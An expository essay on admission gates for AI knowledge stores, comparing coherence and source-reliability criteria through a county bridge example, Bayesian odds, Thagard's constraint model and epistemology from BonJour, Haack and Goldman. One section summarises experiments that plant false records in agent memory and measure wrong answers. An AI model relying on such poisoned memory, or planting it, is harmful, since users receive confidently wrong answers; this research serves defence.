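# Coherence versus source reliability as criteria for admitting knowledge into AI systems

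## What it means to admit a claim

Many AI systems keep what they learn in a record outside the language model and consult it when they answer a question or choose an action. To decide whether to admit a new claim to the record, a system can check whether the claim agrees with what is already there, or whether its source has been right before. Designers can combine the two checks in any proportion. Both have a long history in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. Coherentists hold that a belief is justified when it coheres with other beliefs, while reliabilists hold that it is justified when the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs.

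Admission is the decision to add a claim to the store, the body of claims the system already holds, so that the system later uses it as a premise. Suppose a county roads department runs an assistant that answers questions about its bridges. For one river crossing, the store already holds the claims that the ferry carried paying passengers until 1936 and that the bridge's builder collected the final payment that year. A new claim that the bridge opened in 1936 would agree with both. If the new claim gave 1931 instead, somebody would have run a ferry beside a finished bridge for five years, which is possible but odd. The assistant should also treat a date from the county engineer's register differently from one on a hobbyist's web page.

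### Where the claim goes

The store might be a knowledge graph. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) defines this as a graph of data meant to accumulate and convey knowledge of the real world, with entities as nodes and relations between them as edges. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains a widely used format for such graphs, the Resource Description Framework (RDF), which breaks knowledge into triples of subject, predicate and object. The *RDF 1.2 Primer* (W3C, 2026) gives the example "Bob, is born on, the 4th of July 1990". The department's new entry, "the bridge, opened in, 1936", would have the same form.

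A graph can also hold a triple without asserting it, that is, without claiming that the proposition is true. In an example from W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), a graph records that Bob claims Alice's family name is Liddell, but leaves open whether it is. Admitting a claim means asserting it. The assistant can safely store "The register gives 1931" whatever year the bridge opened, because that is a fact about the register. If it admits "The bridge opened in 1931", it will reason from that date.

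The other common kind of store is agent memory, which is text or records that a language-model agent writes in one session and reads in later ones. The survey *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026) traces the idea to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches an outside source for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. Agent memory also lets the agent write to the store. According to *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026), stored entries affect behaviour through this retrieval step, without changing the model's weights. A false date therefore has no effect until it is retrieved for a question and added to the model's input alongside the other information there.

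Neither kind of store automatically keeps a claim's provenance, the record of where it came from and what it was derived from. W3C's *PROV-DM*, a standard data model for provenance, covers the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data, and treats this information as a basis for judging the data's reliability. For agent memory, the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends that each entry include its source type, time of writing, authoring agent, supporting evidence and update history, among other things. If the assistant stores only "opened in 1936" without these details, a later check cannot assess how reliable the source was, only whether the claim agrees with the rest of the store.

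### What an admitted error does

An AI system can derive new claims from the ones it has stored. In an example from Hogan and colleagues, a graph holds "Santiago is the capital of Chile" and the rule "all capitals are cities", so a program can derive and store "Santiago is a city". The program would derive claims from a false input in the same way. Suppose the assistant admits 1931 as the year the bridge opened, when it actually opened in 1936, and the department inspects every bridge at ninety years. The assistant concludes that the inspection was due in 2021 and stores that date too, which is five years too early, though a reader couldn't tell from the wording of the entry.

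Language-model agents rarely question the accuracy of their memory. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) uses the term "memorization hallucination" for cases where an agent assumes its memory is accurate without checking it. Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured the harm this does in *MemDoctor*. They took questions that an assistant handling text and images had answered correctly, rewrote the stored records behind each answer to give a plausible wrong value, and continued the conversation to its end. As a control, they reordered sentences in the same records without changing any facts. Over 133 planted errors, the assistant answered wrongly 45% of the time, compared with 2% under the control. In 97% of the wrong answers, it quoted an altered record as evidence. Four fifths of the wrong values were still in memory when the conversation ended.

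The planted value raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when no other record or image in the store supported the right answer, and by 10 points when one did. The error was also hard to catch afterwards. When Jiang and colleagues had the model diagnose its own memory without telling it that its answer was wrong, it found no fault in two thirds of these cases.

In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a false statement early in 15-turn conversations, then tried to repair the error three turns later by restoring the dialogue history, the memory, or both. Restoring the dialogue removed 27.5% of the remaining effect, restoring the memory removed 70.2%, and restoring both removed 98.3%. The error did fade from the assistant's ordinary replies over the following twelve turns, though direct questions could still elicit it for longer. The models were small,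 with seven billion parameters, and the size of the effect may differ in larger ones.

Deletion is also only a partial remedy. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that removing a faulty stored rule does not revise the actions an agent took under it, or remove later rules that the agent drew from the record of those actions. Their evidence for this loop is only suggestive, because it consists of associations between earlier and later rules. But the bridge case illustrates the logic, since deleting "1931" leaves "inspection due in 2021" in place.

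### Source, fit and internal coherence

All this gives designers a reason to check claims as they are written into the system. *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann (2006), suggests what to check. It begins with someone at a party who mentions large colonies of wild boar in southern Greenland. Whether to believe this depends on how much the speaker knows about Greenland's fauna and how well the news fits what the listener already believes about boars and cold climates. When several pieces of news arrive together, such as a coming fall in the Japanese stock market and a rise in American unemployment, it also matters whether they are related.

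Bovens and Hartmann consider three factors: the reliability of the source, the fit between the new information and background beliefs, and the internal coherence of the new information. Fit and internal coherence are easy to confuse, but one can favor admitting the information while the other counts against it. For example, the engineer's register might supply three claims at once: the bridge opened in 1931, toll income began in 1931, and a bus route crossed it from 1932. These claims strongly support one another, but as a group they fit just as poorly with the background beliefs about the ferry as the date did alone.

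For a single claim, Bovens and Hartmann define fit as the claim's probability given the background beliefs. In an AI system, the background is the store plus the model's general knowledge. The definition takes this background as given. If the ferry's closing date is wrong, the assistant will compute the fit of every candidate opening date from a false premise, with no sign of the error.

One can use coherence as a test of truth without holding that truth is coherence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, modern coherentists typically offer a theory of when a belief is justified, and either treat truth as correspondence to the facts or take the notion for granted. A coherence theory of truth makes the much stronger claim that being true is cohering with a particular set of propositions, such as those people actually believe.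 Brand Blanshard argued in 1939 that the weaker view leads to the stronger. He reasoned that if truth were correspondence to the facts, a perfectly coherent set of beliefs might still fail to match them, so coherence could not be the test of truth. Since he held that coherence is the test, he concluded that truth must be coherence. The encyclopedia's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* recounts Nicholas Rescher's reply that this argument works only if the test is infallible, because a good but fallible test can still sometimes pass a false claim.

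An engineer needs Rescher's position, which is that coherence is a test of truth and not its definition. The date a bridge opened doesn't depend on the entries in the store, so a recorded date can agree with all of them and still be wrong. If that were impossible, it would make no sense to count an admission gate's mistakes.

### Combining fit with the source

Probability theory has a rule for putting fit and the source together. Express each probability as odds, the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so that 5% becomes 1 to 19. Bayes's rule then reads:

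posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the report arrives, and they reflect how well the claim fits what the system already accepts. The source affects the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. The posterior odds are the odds the system should assign to the claim once it has the report.

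We assess each date as if it were the only one reported. The register's date, 1931, clashes with the ferry, so we give it a prior of 5%. The register is careful, so the probability that it lists 1931 is 0.9 if the bridge opened that year and 0.05 if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 18, which makes the posterior odds 18 to 19, a probability of 49%. The hobbyist's date, 1936, fits the store, so we give it a prior of 50%. The probability that the hobbyist's page lists 1936 is 0.6 if the date is true and 0.3 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is only 2, which makes the posterior odds 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

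| Report | Prior | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior | Gate at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's register: 1931 | 5% | 1 to 19 | 18 | 49% | Reject |
| Hobbyist's page: 1936 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 | 67% | Admit |

A memory gate is a component that accepts or rejects each candidate claim before the system writes it to memory. With a threshold of 60%, it rejects the claim from the better source and accepts the one from the worse source, which is correct on these numbers. However, the result is sensitive to the priors. A claim from the register passes once its prior exceeds about 8%, while one from the hobbyist's page needs a prior of about 43%. If the assistant had been slightly less sure about the ferry, both dates would have passed on their own.

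Bovens and Hartmann write the same rule in another form. They set the reliability *r* of a source at 1 minus the inverse of the likelihood ratio, which gives the register 0.94 and the hobbyist 0.5. With *c* for fit, the posterior probability is

1 / ((1 − *r*)/*c* + *r*)

At *r* = 0 the source is worthless and the posterior equals *c*. At *r* = 1 the source never reports a falsehood, so the posterior is 1 for any claim that was possible to begin with. Between these extremes, better fit always raises the posterior of a single claim if reliability stays fixed. Bovens and Hartmann prove that this guarantee does not extend to the internal coherence of sets of claims.

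A designer need not discard the register's date at 49%. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) lists updating, merging, superseding and quarantining as options alongside adding and rejecting. The assistant could keep the unasserted triple, "the register gives 1931", and wait for more evidence.

### The two errors of a gate

Admitting a false claim lowers a gate's precision, the share of admitted claims that are true. Rejecting a true claim lowers its recall, the share of true candidates that it admits. Admitting the hobbyist's date has a one-in-three chance of storing a false claim, and rejecting the register's date has a 49% chance of excluding a true one.

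Where to set the threshold depends on which error does more harm. A gate at 60% makes sense if a false admission does one and a half times the harm of a lost truth, because 60% is odds of 1.5 to 1. If the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that claims rated at 70% turn out true about 70% of the time, this gate should also achieve a precision of at least 60% over many claims. A higher threshold always risks lowering recall, and the gain in precision may be small. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) raised a threshold from 0.30 to 0.70 in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, recall fell from 1.00 to 0.44 and precision rose only from 0.36 to 0.38, though their labels tracked whether a memory was worth keeping rather than whether it was true. *When to Remember, When to Abstain* (2026) argues for separate thresholds where a confidence score means different things for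 different kinds of assertion.

Published precision figures need careful reading for a related reason. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) counts a stored fact as correct if it matches the context from which the system extracted it. A year that the assistant copies accurately from the hobbyist's page would therefore count as correct, even if the hobbyist got it wrong.

The rule also shows what each criterion leaves out when used alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* describes a strong coherentism on which belonging to a coherent system is necessary and sufficient for justification. A gate built on that principle would omit the likelihood ratio. It would admit 1936 from a page that picked its dates at random, although such a report leaves the probability at 50%. It would still reject 1931 even if the register's chance of giving that year falsely fell from 0.05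 to 0.01, which would raise the posterior to 83%.

A gate based only on the source would ignore the prior. With a cutoff at a likelihood ratio of 10, for example, it would admit the register's date and reject the hobbyist's, the opposite of the combined gate's decisions. It would also admit a clerk's slip that put the opening in 1391, even though a prior of one in ten thousand and the same ratio of 18 would give that year a posterior of about 0.2%.

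All three gates require numbers that somebody has to supply. The prior comes from a store that may already contain errors. Designers usually estimate the likelihood ratio from a source's track record, meaning the share of its past checkable claims that were true, but a new source has no track record.

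## The case for admitting claims that fit existing beliefs

When a source has no track record, the assistant can still compare the source's claims with what it has already stored. Coherentists hold that only other beliefs can support a belief, and that a track record is itself a set of beliefs.

### The regress of reasons

Suppose someone asks the assistant why it holds that the bridge's inspection was due in 2021. It can cite the 1931 opening date and the ninety-year rule. If asked to justify the date, it can cite the engineer's register, and if asked to justify the register, it can cite a past audit. Each reason helps only if it is itself justified. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three ways the series could go. It could stop at a belief that doesn't get its justification from any other belief, as foundationalists hold. It could also continue forever or return to an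 earlier belief. The last option looks hopeless. If the auditors trusted the register because it agreed with the 1931 date, the date is being used to support itself.

The American philosopher Laurence BonJour gave the best-known coherentist answer in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). BonJour denied that justification runs along a series, and argued that it only seems to in conversation because speakers soon reach premises that nobody present disputes. On BonJour's view, a single belief is justified only through the whole system it belongs to. Hauptli's *Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 5* (2013) sets out this view in four stages: a belief can be inferred from other particular beliefs; the overall system of beliefs coheres; that coherence justifies the system; and the system justifies the belief as one of its members.

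However, a claim must itself cohere with the rest of the system, not merely belong to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a belief can be part of a very coherent system without adding anything to the system's coherence. If membership were enough, a store with ten thousand well-connected entries about bridges would justify an unrelated entry about the engineer's shoe size.

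Critics also object that the circularity has only moved, since a system coheres because its members support one another. Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, reply that a program can evaluate all the claims at once, adjusting each to the others until the values settle, so no step treats a disputed claim as an established premise. This shows that mutual support can be definite and computable, though a program can also settle on falsehoods.

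### BonJour's five criteria in a database

A designer needs to know what coherence is before using it to admit claims. BonJour gave five criteria for coherence, and each suggests something to measure in a database.

| BonJour's criterion | What a database could measure |
|---|---|
| A system is coherent only if it is logically consistent | Broken rules, such as two opening years for one bridge |
| Coherence rises with probabilistic consistency | Entries that the rest of the store makes very improbable |
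| Coherence rises with the number and strength of inferential connections | How many entries follow from others, or become more probable given them |
| Coherence falls as the system divides into unconnected subsystems | Groups of entries with no inferences running between them |
| Coherence falls with unexplained anomalies | Entries that call for an explanation the store lacks, such as a ferry running beside a finished bridge |

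Consistency is the strictest of these, because a single contradiction among a million entries makes the whole store incoherent. That is too strict for an admission rule. The Internet Encyclopedia argues that confusion about set theory should not undermine a person's belief that they are in pain, so the relevant system must include only some of the person's beliefs. A database could likewise check coherence topic by topic, or within groups of entries that depend on one another.

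Checking for full consistency also takes a lot of computation. Hauptli quotes an estimate, which the epistemologist Alvin Goldman took from Christopher Cherniak, that an ideal computer would need twenty billion years to work through a truth table for 138 independent propositions. Databases check simple rules instead, such as one opening year per bridge, so they miss contradictions that only emerge from several entries together.

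The criterion about connections has a different flaw in that it favors larger systems, which have more possible connections. Importing a large, well-linked catalogue of road signs would make the department's store more coherent without making its bridge dates more accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests correcting for this by dividing the number of connections by the number of beliefs.

Nobody has worked out how to combine the five criteria. Suppose the store has admitted 1931. Deleting the ferry's closing date would remove an anomaly, but it would also remove any connections between that date and ticket income or staff records. BonJour's theory gives little guidance on whether the store would then be more or less coherent. Until somebody chooses how to weight the criteria, "more coherent" has no definite meaning for a gate, and two reasonable weightings could lead it to admit different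 claims.

### Thagard's constraints, with the bridge as an example

The philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence replaces the five measures with a single total. It rests on seven principles:

1. **Symmetry.** If one proposition coheres with another, the second coheres equally with the first.
2. **Explanation.** A hypothesis coheres with what it explains, and hypotheses that jointly explain something cohere with each other. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker the coherence.
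3. **Analogy.** Similar hypotheses that explain similar evidence cohere.
4. **Data priority.** Propositions that describe the results of observation have some acceptability of their own.
5. **Contradiction.** Contradictory propositions are incoherent with each other.
6. **Competition.** Two propositions that explain the same thing are incoherent with each other, unless one explains the other or they explain something together.
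7. **Acceptance.** The acceptability of a proposition depends on its coherence with the rest of the system.

Thagard and Verbeurgt give a way to calculate coherence. Two claims that fit together have a positive constraint between them, and two that conflict have a negative one. Each constraint has a weight. A program divides the claims into an accepted set and a rejected set. A positive constraint is satisfied if both claims are in the same set, and a negative constraint if they are in different sets. The most coherent division is the one with the highest total weight of satisfied constraints, *W*.

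This example uses five claims about the bridge: it opened in 1936, it opened in 1931, the ferry carried paying passengers until 1936, the builder collected the final payment in 1936, and toll income began in 1931. The weights below are invented, and data priority is left out for now. The first split accepts the 1936 opening, the ferry claim and the payment claim, and rejects the other two. The second accepts everything except the 1936 opening.

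| Pair of claims | Constraint | Weight | Accept 1936, reject 1931 and tolls | Accept all but 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened 1936, ferry until 1936 | Positive: the bridge explains why the ferry stopped | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Opened 1936, final payment 1936 | Positive: completion explains the payment | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Opened 1931, tolls from 1931 | Positive: the opening explains the income | 4 | 4 | 4 |
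| Opened 1931, opened 1936 | Negative: they contradict each other | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Opened 1931, ferry until 1936 | Negative: few people pay for a ferry beside a bridge | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Opened 1936, tolls from 1931 | Negative: an unopened bridge earns no tolls | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total *W*** | | **18** | **18** | **12** |

The first split satisfies every constraint and wins 18 to 12. The 1931 date and the toll claim support each other strongly, but accepting them leaves the ferry and the payment unexplained.

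A gate that judges claims one at a time may never reach this split. Thagard and Verbeurgt warn that such a procedure depends heavily on the order in which it takes the claims. Suppose the store starts with the ferry and the payment, and the gate admits or rejects each new claim, whichever satisfies more weight, and admits it if the two are equal. If 1936 arrives first, the gate admits it, then rejects 1931 and the tolls. If the tolls arrive first, the gate admits them because nothing in the store bears on them. It then admits 1931, because agreement with the tolls (4) outweighs the clash with the ferry (1). When 1936 arrives, the gate rejects it, because rejecting it satisfies 8 units of weight and accepting it only 5. The gate never revisits earlier decisions, so it is left with the worse split.

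Reconsidering the whole store each time is the obvious remedy, but it quickly becomes impractical. The number of possible splits grows from 32 for five claims to more than 10³⁰ for a hundred. Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that finding the best split is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method exists if P does not equal NP, as most computer scientists believe. One approximation method guarantees at least 87.8% of the best possible *W*. Thagard's program ECHO, which uses a neural network, has no such guarantee, but it settled within 200 rounds of updating on every case tried, including some with more than 150 propositions. This is encouraging for a single disputed topic, though a knowledge graph can have millions of entries.

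### What fit can do for a gate

Fit is most obviously useful when nobody has assessed the source. An anonymous page that gives 1936, a year with a prior of 50%, passes the earlier gate's 60% threshold if its likelihood ratio is at least 1.5. If the page gives 1391, a year with a prior of one in ten thousand, it needs a ratio of about 15,000. Very few sources are that reliable, so the assistant can reject 1391 without knowing anything about the page.

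The 1931 date, with a prior of 5%, needs a likelihood ratio of 28.5. To judge that claim, the assistant would need to know who wrote the page. Fit with existing beliefs therefore decides the easy cases, but it is weakest on claims that are surprising but possible, which are the ones a system can learn the most from. An assistant that admitted only claims its store already made probable would learn very little, even though it would rarely make notable mistakes.

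Checking a claim against existing beliefs can also show when a usually reliable source is less reliable. BonJour's examples concern eyesight, which is reliable for the color and shape of ordinary objects nearby. Hauptli's *Supplement* to the same lectures (2013) lists contrasting cases: a friend recognized far off, somebody identified in the dark, a fat man seen in a hall of mirrors. The viewer's eyes work as well as ever in the hall of mirrors, but background knowledge about mirrors gives the viewer reason to discount what they see. Likewise, the engineer's register might be right 95% of the time overall. If the store also holds that a flood destroyed the pages for the 1930s and a clerk rewrote them from memory, the assistant has reason to trust the 1931 entry less than the overall track record alone would justify.

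The most ambitious argument is that nobody can avoid judging claims by fit, because a source's track record is itself a set of beliefs. BonJour's justification of a visual belief has three premises: I have a belief of a certain kind, the viewing conditions are of a certain sort, and beliefs of that kind in those conditions are very likely to be true. The case for trusting the register has the same form. The entry comes from the register, it concerns an ordinary bridge, and the register's entries about ordinary bridges are usually right. Each premise is a stored claim that could be wrong. Somebody found the register "usually right" by comparing it with other records, which they had to trust to make the comparison. Hauptli reports BonJour's admission that an observer has no unproblematic access to objective reliability and has to judge it from within the system of beliefs.

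Foundationalists have a partial answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a young child can be justified in believing there is a computer in front of her without any justified beliefs about the lighting or her eyesight. Perhaps it is enough that her eyes are reliable, whether or not she knows it. This may well be true of the child, but it is less help to a designer, who has to give the gate a reliability figure for the register and needs grounds for choosing it.

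Still, the argument shows only that assessing a source requires other beliefs, not that agreement among those beliefs is enough. If an auditor once checked the register against dates carved on the bridges, the system stores the result as a belief, but that belief is based partly on what the auditor saw on the bridges.

### Misfit as a reason to revise

A more modest position is to use coherence mainly to find problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that signs of incoherence are often a good reason to consider revising one's beliefs, even if coherence is poor evidence of truth.

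The two roles can give different results because a set of beliefs can be neither coherent nor incoherent. The Internet Encyclopedia's example is the set "Joan is sitting", "2+2=4" and "tomorrow is Wednesday", which don't conflict but don't support one another either. Many new claims will neither conflict with a store nor be supported by it. If a page reports that the bridge has green railings, a gate that requires positive support would reject the claim, while a gate that checks only for conflict would admit it. Requiring support makes it hard for a system to learn about any new subject, but checking only for conflict can't keep out falsehoods on subjects the store doesn't cover.

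When a new claim conflicts with an existing entry, either could be wrong. If 1931 conflicts with the ferry's closing date, the error could be in either date or in the assumption that a ferry would stop once the bridge opened. Coherence is more useful if old entries can be challenged too. Thagard and Verbeurgt say that a proper coherence inference should be able to reject claims it accepted earlier, which the one-at-a-time gate could not do. Peter Gärdenfors's coherence view of belief change also deals with what to give up when something new does not fit.

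### Two objections, and what the replies concede

The isolation objection, also called the input objection, is that if coherence is purely a relation among beliefs, there is no obvious reason it should have anything to do with the world. The alternative-systems objection is closely related. For any coherent system, there could be others that are equally coherent but incompatible with it. If coherence were enough for justification, anyone who believed one of these rivals would be justified in believing it too.

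The bridge example already has such a rival. If the two sets in the winning split are swapped, the assistant accepts the 1931 opening and the tolls, and rejects the 1936 opening, the ferry and the payment. *W* is again 18. The two splits would tie whatever the weights, because every constraint depends only on whether two claims are in the same set, and swapping the sets doesn't change that. The constraints can therefore divide the claims into two sets but cannot determine which set to accept. The swapped split also rejects the final payment, which is compatible with a 1931 opening, only because it rejects the 1936 date that explained the payment.

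In the 1985 book, BonJour replied by appealing to "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs, which arise without inference and seem to come from outside, like the belief that there is a red book on the desk. BonJour gave these beliefs no credibility of their own. They were justified by other beliefs in the system, namely that they arose in this way and that beliefs of their kind tend to be true. BonJour added an "Observation Requirement", under which any system containing empirical knowledge must treat a reasonable variety of such beliefs as likely to be true. Hauptli's *Supplement* on chapter 7 (2013) gives the reply to the other objection, which is that the relevant coherence is long-run coherence in a system that somebody actually holds. An invented rival might be coherent as written, but it would have to stay coherent as new observations came in.

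This is good practical advice. If the assistant receives traffic counts and inspection photographs every week, a made-up account of the bridge's present condition will soon conflict with them. The reply is weaker for the opening date, because new observations of the 1930s are rare, and a store could hold the wrong year for decades without any new evidence contradicting it.

This defense of coherentism failed because a rival system can include its own beliefs about which of its beliefs are spontaneous and how often such beliefs are true. To rule out the rival, one must appeal to the fact that its "observations" never occurred, but a coherentist may appeal only to further beliefs. BonJour later conceded "the untenability of a thoroughgoing coherentism" in *Haack on Justification and Experience* (1997).

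The British philosopher Susan Haack, who had made this criticism earlier, states it as a dilemma in *Reply to BonJour* (Haack, 1997). She argues that the Observation Requirement is ambiguous. It might require a system to contain beliefs *that* some of its beliefs come from experience, which is coherentist but doesn't guarantee any input from the world. Or it might require some of the beliefs to actually come from experience. That would guarantee input, but justification would no longer be a matter of relations among beliefs.

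Provenance labels are ambiguous in the same way. An entry marked "source: bridge sensor" may have come from the sensor or from anyone who can type those words into the field. If the assistant checks the label only against other entries, it is in the same position as BonJour's coherentist. To do better, it needs some connection to the sensor besides more entries, such as a channel that only the sensor can write to.

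Thagard concedes this openly in his principle of data priority. Thagard and Verbeurgt call a coherence problem "pure" if it favors no particular claims, and "discriminating" if it favors some without guaranteeing that they will be accepted. They say that every coherence theory implemented on a computer so far has been discriminating. In the bridge example, suppose the ferry, payment and toll claims rest on contemporary records, and each one the assistant accepts adds 1 to *W*. This breaks the tie, raising the 1936 split to 20 and its mirror image to 19. If the toll claim comes from an audited ledger and adds 3 instead, the 1936 split stays at 20 and the mirror image rises to 21. The mirror image then wins because of the ledger's credibility, although the constraints are unchanged.

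The Stanford Encyclopedia classes Thagard's view as weak foundationalism, on which coherence can strengthen beliefs that already have at least slight support but cannot create support from nothing. According to the encyclopedia, most influential coherence theories similarly give a special role to beliefs close to experience. In 1985, BonJour had resisted this approach, arguing against the earlier philosopher C. I. Lewis that witnesses who agree need no initial credibility.

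Haack's own theory, foundherentism, is meant to keep what is right in both foundationalism and coherentism. She compares knowledge to a crossword, in which the clues stand for experience and the completed entries stand for a person's other beliefs. A solver relies on both, and crossing answers can support each other. How justified a belief is depends on how strongly the evidence supports it, how secure the supporting beliefs are independently of it, and how comprehensive the evidence is.

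Independent security would be a useful rule for admitting claims. If a historian worked out the ferry's closing date from the bridge's supposed opening in 1936, the closing date should not count as evidence for 1936, however well the two dates fit. An assistant can apply this rule only if it has recorded how each entry was derived. Comprehensiveness is harder to automate because it concerns evidence the store may not have.

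Haack insists that her view is more than weak foundationalism, because no class of beliefs gets its initial support independently of all the others. Reading a gauge, for example, requires beliefs about gauges. BonJour found it hard to say whether the two views differ, and thought the question was perhaps not clearly defined. The distinction makes little difference to a gate that admits claims to an AI system, because both views give some weight to input from the world and let the rest of the stored beliefs raise or lower that weight.

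BonJour later defended foundationalism. *Coherentism*, a chapter by the philosopher of science John Norton, suggests that this is partly why the literature lost momentum in the early 2000s, but still judges the 1985 book the best statement of coherentism. BonJour's change of mind did not settle the wider question. *A Critical Examination of BonJour's, Haack's, and Dancy's Theory of Empirical Justification* (Christias, 2015) argues that his later foundationalism also fails, as does foundherentism. BonJour himself still expected the correct theory to have a major coherentist component. A coherentist gate cannot supply the 3 for the audited ledger by itself, because somebody must have a reason to trust ledgers beyond their agreement with the rest of the store.

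## The case for admitting claims from reliable sources

Reliabilists can trust an audited ledger simply because ledgers of that kind usually turn out to be right. *What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman, 1979) sets out the best-known reliabilist theory, called process reliabilism. Goldman observes that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization produce unjustified beliefs and often lead to error, while ordinary perception, memory and good reasoning produce justified beliefs that are usually right. He concludes that a belief's justification depends on how reliably the process that caused it produces true beliefs.

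The more reliable the process that produces a belief, the better justified the belief is. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it in the distance. A process can be reliable without being perfect, so a justified belief can be false.

Reasoning and memory need a separate rule because they start from other beliefs. The assistant derived the 2021 inspection date with correct arithmetic but from the wrong opening year. Goldman calls a process conditionally reliable if its outputs are mostly true when its inputs are true. A derived belief is justified if the process is conditionally reliable and the inputs are justified. The regress of reasons stops at processes such as perception, which don't start from beliefs. Goldman concedes in a note that a long series of fairly reliable steps can be very unreliable. If each of ten independent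 steps has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 35%.

### From a process to a track record

In this theory, a process is a repeatable type, because only a type can be right 80% of the time. Its "tendency" to produce truths could mean how often it is right in the actual long run, or how often it would be right in other realistic circumstances as well. Goldman leaves this open, since people ordinarily assume that both figures are close to the frequency they have observed. Judging a source by its track record depends on the same assumption. If the assistant checks ten of the register's entries and finds nine right, it uses that frequency to predict how likely the next entry is to be right.

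Goldman counted only processes inside the believer's nervous system, so the care a clerk took over the register would not affect whether a person who read it was justified in believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* presents a counterargument by the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. Wilma's reliable friend Fred tells her that Barney has been at a conference all day. In one version Fred knows this, and in the other he invents it and happens to be right. Wilma's own thinking is equally good in both, but she seems to have knowledge only in the first. Goldberg concludes that the speaker's process matters too. A gate's designer has to agree, because an assistant that copies every entry perfectly is only as accurate as the entries.

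### Sources nobody has checked

The Scottish philosopher David Hume held that trust in witnesses rests on "no other principle than our observation of the veracity of human testimony". His contemporary Thomas Reid thought testimony deserved the same default trust as perception. Reid held that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what they are told, and that they have some sense of when not to trust a speaker.

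Modern reductionists follow Hume in requiring positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and these reasons must not rest on further testimony. Global reductionists want evidence that testimony in general is reliable, while local reductionists want evidence about the speaker on this occasion. Non-reductionists follow Reid in not requiring such reasons. If a web page by an unknown author gives a date for the bridge's last repainting, each position suggests a different rule for admitting the claim.

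| Position | What the hearer needs | Rule for a source never seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Global reductionism | Observed evidence that testimony is generally reliable | Assume the average accuracy of sources already checked |
| Local reductionism | Observed evidence about this speaker, or this kind of report in this setting | Hold the claim until there is such evidence |
| Non-reductionism | No undefeated reason for doubt | Admit the claim unless something counts against it |
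| Jennifer Lackey's hybrid view | Enough evidence to make trust not irrational, and a speaker who is in fact reliable | Admit on modest evidence, without being able to confirm the second condition |

All of these views have awkward consequences. A global reductionist may have to check Alice's word against Bill's, and Bill's against Carly's, to confirm that people generally speak the truth. Local reductionism seems to imply that a traveler in a new country shouldn't believe a stranger's directions to the hotel, although some defenders reply that the setting provides evidence. Lackey challenges non-reductionism by imagining that aliens drop a notebook containing a report, in what looks like English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. Nothing counts against the report, but it would be irrational to believe it.

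Default trust is the weakest of these rules for an automated gate. Reid's argument depends partly on the hearer's sense of when to be suspicious, and a gate has only the checks its designers built in. Default trust also doesn't help when sources conflict. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, points out that a hearer may have some initial entitlement to believe each of two speakers, but not to believe both if they contradict each other. To choose between the register's 1931 and the hobbyist's 1936 by source reliability, the assistant needs evidence about how reliable each source is.

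### Estimating a record from few checks

Someone can gather such evidence without understanding how the source gets its answers. Goldman's example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Only an expert could have made this prediction in 2000, but anyone there on the day can see whether it is true. Similarly, the assistant can't judge an engineer's reasoning about a cracked beam, but it can later check a sensor to see whether the recommended repair stopped the movement.

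With only a few checks, the raw share of correct claims is misleading. One correct claim out of one doesn't make a source infallible. A standard correction begins with a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely before any checks. If the source is then right in *k* of *n* checks, its expected accuracy is

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

This has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. A source that was right nine times out of ten gets 10/12, or 83%.

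| Right | Checks | Expected accuracy | Chance that the true accuracy is below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | 67% | 64% |
| 9 | 10 | 83% | 32% |
| 90 | 100 | 89% | Under 1% |

A designer with better information can use a different prior. If new sources have averaged 70% accuracy, the gate could start each one with seven imaginary successes and three imaginary failures, which is the global reductionist's rule in numerical form. A source that then passed nine of ten checks would have an expected accuracy of 16/20, or 80%. A designer who favored default trust might start with nineteen successes and one failure. That gate's estimates would change slowly, and a source that failed its first ten checks would still have an expected accuracy of 63%.

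A source's likelihood ratio depends on how its errors are distributed as well as on its accuracy. The earlier ratio of 18 for the register assumes that it is right 90% of the time and that its errors are split evenly between two wrong years, which gives 0.9 divided by 0.05. If the 90% is only an uncorrected score of nine out of ten, the corrected ratio is 10/12 divided by 1/12, or 10, and the posterior for 1931 drops from 49% to 34%.

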